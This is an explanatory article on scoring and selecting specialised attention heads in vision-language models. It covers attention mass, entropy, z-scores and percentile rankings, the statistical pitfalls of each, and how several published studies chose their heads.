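# Identifying specialised attention heads with z-scores and percentile rankings, and the statistical pitfalls

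## What an attention head is and how its attention is scored

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. It sets how much each piece of the input draws on the other pieces. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers often call a few of them specialised because their attention to some target, such as the part of an image that a question is about, is unusually high or narrow. Finding these heads requires a score for every head, a baseline for comparison, and a rule for deciding which scores are unusual enough. The usual rules use z-scores, percentile ranks or p-values, which measure different things and can classify the same head differently.

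### From tokens to attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Every layer contains several attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as gathering information from the tokens up to the current one and adding the result to the current token's vector.

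The amounts come from a matching step. The head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current token $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for every token $j$ that it can draw on. The better the query matches a key, the larger the attention weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens visible from position $i$. This operation, called softmax, makes every weight positive and each row of weights add up to 1, so the full weight is always distributed among the visible tokens, even when none of them is relevant. The head then multiplies a third vector for each token, its value vector, by the token's weight and adds up the products. A heavily weighted token with a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing, which is why Ferrando and colleagues caution that the weights alone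 do not account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

A vision-language model extends this scheme to pictures. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, divide such a model into a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder computes features for small patches of the image, and the projector converts them into vectors of the width that the language model takes as input. In Qwen3-VL, an openly available model family that recurs in this research, the projector also compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image of 896 × 896 pixels has 56 × 56 patches of 16 pixels a side, which become 784 tokens after compression, the figure given in *VTCBench* (2025). The language model then handles image tokens much as it handles words.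 In Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, the patch vectors are placed in the context like the embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) points out, however, that every patch in the vision encoder can attend to every other, while a token in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can attend to the image patches but not the reverse. Researchers who want to know which patches matter for a question therefore use the attention rows of text tokens. Kang and colleagues take the last text token's row and keep the entries for the image. Other studies average the rows of all the question's tokens, or of the answer's tokens as the model generates them.

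### What "specialised" and "localised" mean

Some of the interest in specialised heads is practical. Deng and Yang (2025), in *MaskCD*, wanted to reduce hallucination, the tendency of these models to describe things that are not in the picture. They looked for "image heads" that attend heavily to image tokens, disabled those heads to get a deliberately poor prediction, and subtracted it from the normal one. Kang and colleagues used the attention maps of just three heads to outline objects, with no further training of the model. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, wanted a cleaner measurement of attention for studying how language models count letters in a sequence, because an average over all heads would have mixed attention to the letters with attention that serves other functions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*,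 give a structural reason for the interest in heads, which is that the heads of a layer compute independently, so a researcher can switch one off and leave the others running.

The word "specialised" has no agreed definition. In *RADAR* (2025), a head is specialised if the entropy of its attention, a measure of spread, falls below a fixed cut-off, typically 1.5, regardless of where that attention lands. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a specialised head in a vision encoder consistently attends more to object tokens than to background tokens, or the reverse. *Head Pursuit* (2025) measures how much of the variation in a head's output a given concept explains, without considering where the head attends. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the most demanding definition, under which specialised heads must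 be few and recur across model families, and disabling them must harm the model's performance.

"Localised" is ambiguous in another way, because it can refer to a place in the image or a place in the model. Kang and colleagues use "localization heads" for heads whose attention maps consistently show where an object is in the image. Ferrando and colleagues use localising a behaviour to mean finding the parts of the network responsible for a prediction. A head can be localised in the image sense while the behaviour it seems to serve depends on other heads.

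Attention heads may not be specialised in every transformer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tested this in an image classifier with 12 heads per layer. It measured how unevenly activity and contribution to the output were spread across the heads, then compared the result with random groupings of the same hidden dimensions. The spread was slightly more uneven across the real heads than across the random groups, but the difference was smaller than the ordinary variation between images. The study examined a classifier, not a vision-language model, and did not measure attention to a target, so it cannot refute the claims about image heads, but it does show that specialisation needs evidence in each case.

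The scores below describe only attention, and attention weights by themselves are weak evidence that a model uses what a head attends to. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same prediction, and others in which removing heavily attended tokens changed little. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) say in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that where a head attends is a correlation, and that evidence of use has to come from an intervention.

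### Three ways to score a row of attention

The simplest score is attention mass, the sum of a head's weights on a chosen set of target tokens $T$. One row of weights is rarely enough, so researchers average over several. In the general form that Kadir and Sonntag use, the score of head $h$ is

$$M_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \, \sum_{j \in T_x} \, \sum_{i \in S_x} \frac{a^{h}_{ij}(x)}{|S_x|}$$

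where $x$ runs over $N$ inputs, $S_x$ is the set of tokens whose rows the researcher reads, $|S_x|$ is their number, and $T_x$ is the target in that input. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Mass depends on the size of the target. In the prompts that Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) used in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, an average input had about 650 tokens, of which 576 came from the image. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything would put 0.89 of it on the image without any preference for pictures, and a head with a mass of 0.60 would be attending to the image less than evenly. The remedy is to divide the mass by the share that uniform attention would give:

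$$R_h = \frac{M_h}{|T|/K}$$

with $K$ the number of visible tokens. (Where target size or context length varies between inputs, the division comes before the averaging.) A value of 1 means no preference, and 3 means three times the even share. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, introduced this ratio under the name "sieve bias" for BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, and noted that a randomly initialised head should score about 1. Trained heads seldom spread their attention evenly, though. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and similar language models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads, although it carries almost no information. Tokens like this go by the name of attention sinks. Uniform attention is thus a convenient reference point and a poor picture of an ordinary head.

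Concentration needs a separate measure, because mass does not reveal how the weights are distributed within the target or outside it. Xue and colleagues use normalised entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j \ln a_j}{\ln K}$$

Normalised entropy is 0 when all the attention falls on one token and 1 when the attention is uniform. Dividing by $\ln K$ matters because the largest possible entropy grows with context length, so a fixed cut-off on raw entropy is stricter for long prompts than for short ones. Bi and colleagues reverse the scale, reporting concentration as 1 minus the normalised value. Their formula divides by a base-2 logarithm but doesn't state the base of the logarithm in the entropy. If that logarithm is natural, as it is by default in most code, uniform attention scores 0.31 instead of 0. Kang and colleagues use a variant, spatial entropy, that reflects whether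 the attended patches form a single cluster.

Normalised entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the attention, so shuffling the weights among the tokens leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose eight tokens are visible: a start token, two background patches, two patches that show a dog, and three words of a question about the dog. The dog patches are the target, and their even share of the attention is 2/8, or 0.25.

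| Head | Start token | Each background patch | Each dog patch | Each question word | Mass on dog | Ratio to uniform | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink head | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Diffuse head | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| Dog head | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 3.52 | 0.57 |

The sink head's attention is by far the most concentrated of the three, but almost none of it goes to the dog. The diffuse head spreads its attention almost evenly, yet still puts twenty times as much on the dog as the sink head does. Ranking the heads by low entropy would place the sink head above the dog head, even though the dog head is the one a researcher would want.

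Real models produce the same pattern inside the image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual sink as an image token that lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times its even share of the attention on the image. At the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where the effect peaked, about four such tokens per image received 66% of the attention from the question's tokens to the image. These figures are averages over heads, so they do not show which heads are sink heads. Editing the sinks away changed accuracy by at most three percentage points in the four affected models whose layers all attend to the full context.

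Normalising can also mislead if it hides how little attention a score is based on. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) searched the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers of 32) for those that follow whichever panel of a comic strip a question asks about. They used each head's raw attention mass on the panel, without dividing it by the head's total attention to the image. A head with 0.002 of its attention on the image, all of it on the right panel, would get a perfect score with that division but only 0.002 without it.

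### Comparing heads, and testing one head

Once each head has a score, a z-score across heads expresses how far one of them stands from the rest:

$$z_h = \frac{M_h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score of a group of heads and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The group may be one layer, the whole model, or only the layers whose weights the researcher recorded. Xue and colleagues, for example, recorded five layers per model and ranked the heads within those. The percentile rank is cruder: it is the share of heads in the group that score below the head in question.

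Suppose eight heads have attention masses of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.07, so the top head is 0.23 above it. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0612. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.0875, and a z-score of 2.63. Dividing by 7 instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.0935, and a z-score of 2.46. A researcher who calls a head specialised when its z-score exceeds 2.5 would therefore accept this head under the first convention and reject it under the second. The researcher may not have chosen the convention deliberately, because the Python library NumPy divides by the number of values by default, while pandas divides by one less. The disagreement is hard to avoid with so few heads, because a small group also limits how large any z-score can be.

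The top head's percentile rank is 87.5%, since seven of the eight heads score lower. Percentile rank depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 87.5% if the top head had scored 0.06, just ahead of the next two. Its z-score (with the population formula) would drop from 2.63 to 1.63, because z-scores also depend on how far apart the scores are.

Neither number takes account of how much a head's score varies from one input to the next. For that, a researcher can set up a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the data might contradict. Pande and colleagues used the claim that a head's mean ratio to uniform attention, over all input sentences, is no higher than some threshold $\tau$. They then computed a z-statistic across inputs,

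$$Z = \frac{\bar{x} - \tau}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the head's mean score over $N$ inputs and $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores over those inputs. The denominator is the standard error, the typical amount by which such a mean would shift with a fresh sample of inputs. From $Z$ comes the p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Pande and colleagues gave a head its role when the p-value fell below 0.05. One of their heads shows why they bothered. Its average ratio was above 3, but the scores were so skewed and so widely scattered over sentences that a test of whether the true mean exceeded 3 failed.

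The z-score across heads and the z-statistic across inputs are easy to confuse because both are called z. The z-score compares a head with other heads and divides by the spread among heads, while the z-statistic concerns a single head and divides by the uncertainty of that head's mean. In the example, a head that scored 0.05 is unremarkable among its seven neighbours, with a z-score of −0.23. But suppose that uniform attention would give 0.04, and that the head's mass had a standard deviation of only 0.01 over 400 prompts. The standard error is then 0.0005 and the z-statistic is 20, which is overwhelming evidence that the head attends to the target slightly more than it would under uniform attention.

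With more inputs, the test statistic $Z$ can also keep growing, while a z-score across heads settles towards a fixed value. Suppose a head's mean ratio is 3.2 with a standard deviation of 2.5. With 100 inputs, a one-sided test against a threshold of 3 gives $Z$ = 0.8 and a p-value of 0.21. With 1,000 inputs and the same mean and spread, $Z$ is 2.5 and the p-value is 0.006. The head is equally selective in both cases, but the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of its mean.

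For the same reason, a researcher can't convert the top head's z-score of 2.63 into a p-value using a table of the normal distribution. The table would give about 0.004, but that value assumes that head scores under the null hypothesis are normally distributed with the mean and standard deviation of these eight, and that the researcher chose the head before seeing the scores. Seven low scores and one high one provide little evidence of a normal distribution, and the head was singled out only because it scored highest. Even a properly computed p-value needs correcting when a researcher tests many heads at once.

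## Studies that rank heads by attention scores

Researchers were looking for specialised heads in language models by 2019. Kang and colleagues cite two studies from that year as evidence that heads have distinct characteristics: *What Does BERT Look At?* by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* by Voita, Talbot and colleagues. Gandikota and Bau credit Voita and colleagues with helping to show that a small subset of heads contributes most of a model's performance, so researchers can remove most of the others.

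Selecting heads by attention score requires a rule for how high a score must be. For vision-language models, Kang and colleagues based the cut-off on the shape of the score curve, Deng and Yang fixed a share of attention in advance, and Gandikota and Bau took a set number of top-ranked heads.

### Localization heads

Kang and colleagues looked for heads whose attention maps show the location of the object named in a phrase. They drew 1,000 image-phrase pairs at random from the training set of RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with short descriptions of objects in them (3.6 words on average). For every pair they recorded the attention from the last text token to each image token. They left out the first two layers, which earlier research had found to work differently from the rest.

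Kang and colleagues began with attention mass, averaging each head's mass on the whole image over the 1,000 pairs and sorting the heads from lowest to highest. Most heads have a low mass, so the sorted curve stays nearly flat before it climbs. They set the cut-off at the point of maximum curvature, where the curve bends most sharply. The cut-off is 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, and between 0.18 and 0.42 in six other models.

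A threshold of 0.24 is low in absolute terms. In a prompt like those of Bi and colleagues, attention spread evenly over all tokens would put about 0.89 of the total on the image, so a head at 0.24 gives the image little more than a quarter of that share. It passes because most other heads attend to the image even less. The reason is probably that attention sinks such as the first token take so much of the total.

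The released code seems to find the bend differently. According to Gandikota and Bau, who adapted it to Qwen3-VL-8B, the code draws a straight line between the two ends of the sorted curve and takes the point farthest from it. On a smooth curve, that point need not be where the curvature peaks. The difference probably matters little for the final choice, because Kang and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.8 in four models and got the same top three heads each time. If those heads pass a cut-off of 0.8, they must put at least that share of their attention on the image.

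For the heads above the cut-off, Kang and colleagues then measured how tightly the attended patches cluster. They arranged a head's weights on the image tokens back into the grid of the image and marked every patch whose weight was above the mean of the map. Marked patches that touch, including at the corners, form a cluster. Spatial entropy is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the sizes of the clusters $C_1, \dots, C_N$:

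$$H_{\text{sp}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \ln p_n, \qquad p_n = \frac{|C_n|}{|C_1| + \dots + |C_N|}$$

Suppose the grid has 6 × 6 patches, and that a head marks one block of six patches and two stray patches elsewhere. The shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.216 + 0.260 + 0.260, or 0.74. Other maps on the same grid would score as follows:

| Marked patches | Cluster sizes | Spatial entropy |
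|---|---|---|
| One block on the object | 8 | 0 |
| The whole left half of the image | 18 | 0 |
| Two equal blocks | 4 and 4 | 0.69 |
| One block and two stray patches | 6, 1 and 1 | 0.74 |
| Eight scattered patches | 1 each | 2.08 |

A low value means only that the marked patches are connected. A head that attends slightly more to the left half of every image has a spatial entropy of 0, the same as a head that attends to exactly the object. A head that splits its attention evenly between two objects scores better than one that attends to the right object and two other patches. Marking the patches also discards the size of the weights, so a head with a thousandth of its attention on the image can still produce a single cluster. The cut-off on mass is meant to exclude such heads.

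Kang and colleagues state in their appendix that spatial entropy ranges from 0 to 1, but under their formula a map with three equal clusters scores ln 3, or about 1.10. Dividing every score by the same constant would correct the range without changing the ranking. Dividing each map's score by the logarithm of its own number of clusters would change the ranking, because a map with two equal blocks and a map with eight equal, scattered patches would both score 1.

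The last step turns 1,000 separate rankings into one. For each image-phrase pair, Kang and colleagues took the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy, and then counted how often each head appeared among the ten:

$$f_h = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x=1}^{1000} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h \text{ is among the ten lowest-entropy heads for pair } x\,\big]$$

Kang and colleagues call $f_h$ the selection frequency. It depends only on how the heads rank within each image, so a cluttered photograph that scatters every head's attention counts the same as a simple one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 ranked first and head 13 of the same layer ranked second. They ran the calculation five times and averaged the results. The same three heads stayed at the top when they selected anywhere from one to fourteen heads per image instead of ten.

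None of these steps uses the object's true position, so that position can serve as an independent check. Kang and colleagues compared each head's marked patches with a hand-drawn outline of the object. They measured the overlap with intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In every model they tested, heads with a higher selection frequency tended to overlap the object more, with a rank correlation above 0.7.

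The correlation covers only heads with a selection frequency of at least 1%, so it can't be used to tell how many accurate heads the procedure almost never chose. The threshold is easy to meet, since ten places shared equally among the 960 heads of the other 30 layers would give each head 1.04%, and the cut-off on mass leaves fewer heads to share them. Some of the correlation may also come from compactness alone. Objects are connected regions, so a map with one large cluster can overlap an object better than a map of scattered patches can, whether or not the head responds to the phrase. Comparing each map with the outline of a different object in the same photograph would separate the effect of compactness from that of the phrase.

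Stronger evidence comes from using the heads to find objects. Kang and colleagues took the three most frequently selected heads, smoothed their attention maps, added them together, marked the patches above the mean and drew a box around the largest region. They counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. They tested the method on the RefCOCO validation set, which is separate from the data they used to choose the heads. With three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B, it found the right box 87.2% of the time. GroundVLP, the best earlier method that wasn't trained on the task, reached 65.0%, while Shikra and Ferret, two models of the same size as LLaVA-1.5-13B that were trained on it, reached 87.8% and 89.5%. The smallest model in the study, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, reached 73.2% with three heads.

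Kang and colleagues also tested which parts of the procedure matter, again with LLaVA-1.5-13B. Choosing heads by mass alone gave 23.9% correct boxes, and choosing them by spatial entropy alone gave 31.3%. Using both criteria but choosing new heads for each image gave 67.4%, about 20 points lower than using the same three heads for every image. A head that forms one neat cluster in a single image may be attending to the wrong thing by chance, and requiring the same heads to do well across images removes many of these cases. This requirement would not remove a head that attends to the same region in every image. Gandikota and Bau report that the released code has a separate filter for one such case, which drops heads whose attention concentrates on the bottom row of the image.

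The choice of how many heads to use has some empirical basis. When Kang and colleagues outlined objects in the RefCOCO validation set with one to five heads, the average score over ten models rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, and fell to 58.9 with five. The paper gives the average for four heads as 65.4, but the ten scores average 66.6. Three and four heads are thus nearly equivalent. Adding a fifth clearly lowers the score in every model, so only the few highest-ranked heads are useful for this task.

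### Image heads

Deng and Yang needed a broader group of heads because they wanted to reduce hallucination by cutting off as much of the model's access to the image as they could. It did not matter to them where in the image a head attended. They asked the model for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs from COCO 2014, a standard image collection, and recorded each head's attention mass on the whole image at every token of the description.

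Their appendix sets out the rule. For head $h$ and generated token $t$, let $A_{t,h}$ be the mass on the image, and count the tokens at which it exceeds a cut-off $\tau$:

$$C_h = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{t,h} > \tau\big]$$

Every head with $C_h > 0$ is an image head, however large the count, so a head qualifies if its largest mass over all the tokens exceeds $\tau$. The descriptions in LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 128 tokens, which makes $T$ about 64,000. With a cut-off of 0.95, the rule includes a head that puts 0.96 of its attention on the image at one of those tokens and almost none at the others, but excludes a head that puts 0.94 on the image at every token.

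A rule based on a maximum selects many heads. The table gives Deng and Yang's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads. The last two columns come from a hallucination test on 500 COCO photographs. They show the share of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the picture, and the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture.

| Cut-off | Image heads | Share of all heads | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated |
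|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | – | – | 50.2% | 15.4% |
| 0.95 | 192 | 18.8% | 46.8% | 12.9% |
| 0.9 | 238 | 23.2% | 40.6% | 10.8% |
| 0.8 | 315 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.7 | 364 | 35.5% | 48.4% | 13.0% |
| 0.6 | 424 | 41.4% | 49.6% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 506 | 49.4% | 54.8% | 14.4% |

To get the hallucination figures, Deng and Yang ran the model twice for every token, once normally and once with the output of the image heads set to zero. They then combined the two sets of logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to each possible next token:

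$$\ell_{\text{final}} = (1 + \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{normal}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{masked}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction penalises words the model would have favoured even without the image heads. The cut-off controls how degraded the second run is. Deng and Yang reason that if they mask too few heads, the degraded run still contains useful information about the picture, and the subtraction removes that information. If they mask too many, they also disable heads that contribute little to vision, and the contrast becomes less precise.

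The results fit that account only loosely. At a cut-off of 0.8, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object is almost as low as at 0.9, but the share of objects that are hallucinated is back near its value under ordinary decoding. Each percentage in the fourth column is based on 500 descriptions, so its standard error is about 2.2 points, and the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 is well within that. The improvement from 50.2% to 40.6% is about three standard errors if the two sets of descriptions are treated as independent, so it is probably real. Its size is less certain, because Deng and Yang compared six cut-offs on this test and reported the best one as their main result on it. Hallucination appears to get worse at a cut-off of 0.5, but that difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

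Even a clear optimum at 0.9 would show only that masking this many heads, chosen this way, produces a helpful contrast, not that LLaVA-1.5-7B has 238 specialised heads. Masking an equal number of heads chosen at random from the others lowered the first hallucination measure to 44.0%, so a good part of the benefit doesn't depend on image heads.

The same cut-off can also select very different numbers of heads in different models. Qwen-VL-7B, the other model in the study, also has 1,024 heads, but a cut-off of 0.95 selects 395 of them, about twice as many as in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Deng and Yang had to raise the cut-off to 0.99 to reduce the number to 248. A count of image heads therefore means little without the cut-off, and a difference between two models at the same cut-off may partly reflect how their prompts divide between text and image tokens.

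Gandikota and Bau describe a different rule in the code that Deng and Yang released. They say the code sums each head's attention mass on the image in a single forward pass (one run of the model over its input), converts the sums into z-scores within each layer, and flags heads with a z-score above 2.5. The rule they describe compares each head with the other heads in its layer, whereas Deng and Yang's appendix contains no z-score and compares each head with a fixed share of attention.

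The two rules can give opposite results. If all 32 heads in a layer put 0.96 of their attention on the image, the published rule selects every head at a cut-off of 0.95, while the z-score rule selects none because no head stands out. If 31 heads put 0.01 on the image and one puts 0.10, the published rule selects none, while the z-score rule selects the head at 0.10, which has a z-score of 5.6 even though 90% of its attention goes elsewhere.

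The z-score rule also could not have produced the counts in the table in a single pass. If $m$ of the $n$ heads in a layer share one high value and the rest share one low value, each of the $m$ heads has a z-score of $\sqrt{(n-m)/m}$, which is the highest that $m$ heads can all reach. With 32 heads, that is 2.65 for four heads and 2.32 for five, so at most four heads per layer can exceed 2.5. A model with 32 layers can therefore have at most 128 such heads, but the smallest count in the table is 192.

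The published counts don't quite fit the published rule either. If a single high value is enough to select a head, adding images can never remove one. Yet when Deng and Yang increased the sample from 300 images to 500, the number of image heads fell from 198 to 192 at a cut-off of 0.95, and from 250 to 238 at 0.9. Eleven of the 198 heads selected after 300 images are missing from the set selected after 1,000. The changes are also strangely regular. From 100 images to 300, the counts at all six cut-offs rise by exactly 20, and from 500 to 1,000 they all rise by exactly 10. Anyone who reuses the term "image head" should state the rule in full, since neither the appendix nor the reported code accounts for all the numbers.

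### Gaze heads

A head can have a high image mass without responding to the question. Gandikota and Bau therefore looked for heads whose attention shifts when the question changes. They used comic strips, which they contrast with ordinary photographs, because the panels have clear borders and a fixed order, so the right place to attend is never in doubt.

They built 500 strips from a corpus of comics, each with six consecutive panels side by side in one image. For each strip they asked Qwen3-VL-8B six versions of the same question, which differed only in the number of the panel: what is happening in the first panel from the left, in the second, and so on. In each case they took the attention row of the last token of the prompt and added up the weights on each panel's image tokens. Averaged over the strips, this gives every head a 6 × 6 matrix. The entry $A_{k,j}$ is the mass on panel $j$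 when the question is about panel $k$, and the gaze score is the mean of the diagonal:

$$G_h = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^{h}_{k,k}$$

Using raw mass excludes heads that barely attend to the image, but a head can still get a moderate score without following the question. A head that puts 0.15 of its attention on each panel, whatever the question is, has a gaze score of 0.15. A head that always puts 0.90 on the first panel and nothing on the others also scores 0.15, because one of the six diagonal entries is 0.90 and the rest are 0. A head that puts 0.12 on the correct panel every time and nothing on the others scores 0.12 and ranks below both, although it is the only one of the three that follows the question.

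This effect has a limit. If a head's attention does not depend on the question, all six rows of its matrix are the same, and the diagonal adds up to the head's total mass on the image. The gaze score is then one sixth of that mass, which cannot exceed 0.167 whatever the panel widths. A score above 0.167 proves that the head's attention depends at least partly on the question, but a lower score is inconclusive. Subtracting the mean of the 30 off-diagonal entries from the score would show whether this is true of the three heads in the example, which would then score 0, 0 and 0.12.

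Most of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score 0.05 or less, but a long tail extends past 0.5, so the top heads do follow the question. Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads (8.7% of the total) gaze heads. Whether the hundredth clears the limit of 0.167 depends on how quickly the tail falls off. They chose 100 because forcing that many heads to attend to a chosen panel changed the model's answers most reliably, not because of a gap in the scores. By the same test, the best number was 10 of 448 heads in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 500 of 4,096 in the 32-billion-parameter version, so the cut-off depends on the model.

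Two other measurements support the ranking without changing any head's attention. The search covered all 36 layers, but the highest-scoring heads lie mostly in layers 20 to 28. Gandikota and Bau had already found the same band in a separate experiment. They put a random letter on each panel and asked the model for the letter on a given panel, with and without an instruction to read the comic in reverse. For each layer, they computed a direction from the difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases. Adding that direction during an ordinary question made the model count from the other end of the strip, but only if they added it somewhere in layers 20 to 28. The experiment tested whole layers rather than individual heads, so it supports the location of the gaze heads more than their identity.

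In the other measurement, Gandikota and Bau asked the model to describe the panels in order and tracked the attention of the 100 gaze heads through the generated text, this time weighting it by the size of the value vectors. The heads' attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, moved to the second within a few tokens of the text doing so, and continued through all six. When they asked for the reverse order, the attention moved from right to left. A set of 100 randomly chosen other heads showed no such pattern. This result matters because the heads were ranked at a single position, the end of a short question, and their behaviour might have been limited to questions of that form.

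Gandikota and Bau compared their heads with those of the two earlier studies by applying all three selection rules to Qwen3-VL-8B. Only 13 heads appear in all three top-100 sets, but they did not apply the earlier rules exactly as published. For image heads, they averaged each head's within-layer z-score over the comic-strip questions and took the heads with the highest averages, which is the rule in the code rather than the one in the appendix. For localization heads, they averaged each head's attention maps over all the questions and strips before computing spatial entropy. The published method computes spatial entropy for each image and counts how often a head does well.

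That change could put the heads that should rank well at a disadvantage. A head that attends to whichever panel the question is about has a compact map for each question, but its average map over six questions covers the whole strip, and the patches above the mean are then likely to be scattered. A head that attends to the third panel regardless of the question keeps its compact map. The small overlap between localization heads and gaze heads may be partly due to this averaging.

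### What a ranking alone establishes

A top-K set always contains K heads, whatever the score measures. Even a model with random weights would have 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152, or 8.7%. By contrast, a fixed cut-off, or a bound like the 0.167 for gaze scores, can select no heads. In Bunny-3B, a smaller vision-language model, Gandikota and Bau's scoring procedure produced a ranked list as it did elsewhere, but forcing the listed heads' attention onto a panel never raised accuracy to the level of random guessing.

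A ranking establishes the order of heads under one score, on one set of inputs. It means more when the top heads also do well on something the score did not include. The localization heads passed a demanding test of this kind: Kang and colleagues chose them without using the objects' positions, and the heads then located objects in new photographs. This shows that those heads' attention contains information about the object's position.

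One comparison in the same study suggests that the model often does not use that information. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to state an object's position, it gave a correct box for 5.3% of the phrases in RefCOCOg, a related dataset with longer descriptions. A box drawn from the attention of three of its heads was correct for 84.3%. They suggest that these heads may give only indirect support when the model generates text in the ordinary way. The model may also be poor at writing coordinates, and it could still use the same attention to describe the object or answer questions about it. But an observer can still read information from the heads' attention that does not reach the model's answer.

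Park and colleagues raise the same objection to the localization heads, which Kang and colleagues identified by the shape of their attention without testing whether the model depends on them. Park and colleagues argue that high attention to the right region does not show that a head is necessary for finding it. In their own study, they treated the ranking as a list of candidates. They scored the heads in several ways, masked the highest-ranked heads under each score, and kept the score for which masking reduced accuracy the most.

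## What z-scores, percentiles and baselines do to a ranking

The choice of candidate heads for a masking experiment depends on the selection rule as well as on the heads themselves. A z-score cut-off can reject a head that attends almost entirely to the target, and a percentile rule selects heads even when none stands out. Both effects follow from arithmetic, so they can occur in any model.

### The largest possible z-score

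A head's z-score has an upper limit, because a high score raises the standard deviation as well as the head's distance from the mean. Suppose a head lies a distance $D$ above the mean of $n$ heads. Distances from the mean always add up to zero, so the other $n-1$ distances add up to $-D$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $-D/(n-1)$ each, which gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i-\mu)^2 \;\ge\; D^2 + (n-1)\frac{D^2}{(n-1)^2} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,D^2$$

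Dividing by $n$ for the population variance, or by $n-1$ for the sample variance, and then comparing $D$ with the square root gives the two limits:

$$z_{\text{population}} \le \sqrt{n-1}, \qquad z_{\text{sample}} \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A head reaches the limit when all the other heads have equal scores. With eight heads, the limit is 2.65 under the population formula and 2.47 under the sample formula, so a cut-off of 2.5 under the sample formula can never select a head. In the earlier eight-head example, tripling the top head's attention mass from 0.30 to 0.90 would raise its population z-score only from 2.63 to 2.64, because it was already close to the limit.

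*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives the same limit for the sample formula and credits it to Shiffler. For ten values the limit is 2.85, so the popular cut-off of 3 can never flag anything in a set that small. The limit for the population formula is 5.57 in a layer of 32 heads and 33.9 across 1,152 heads, so a single strong head can easily exceed the cut-off, but several strong heads in the same set may not.

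### Strong heads that hide one another

The limit of four image heads per layer comes from a short calculation. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ heads share a high score $s$ and the rest score zero. The mean is $ks/n$ and the population standard deviation is $s\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$, so each strong head has

$$z = \frac{s - ks/n}{s\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

The score $s$ cancels, so the z-score is the same whether the strong heads put 0.10 or 0.90 of their attention on the target. In a layer of 32 heads with a cut-off of 2.5, four equally strong heads are all selected, but if a fifth head is equally strong, none are. Even when the scores are unequal, the average z-score of any $k$ heads cannot exceed the same limit.

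Rearranging the formula shows that $k$ of the $n$ heads can all pass a cut-off $c$ only if $k/n$ is below $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 13.8% when $c$ is 2.5.

| Heads compared | Highest z-score (population) | Highest z-score (sample) | Most heads that can exceed 2.5 (population) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.32 | 3.18 | 1 |
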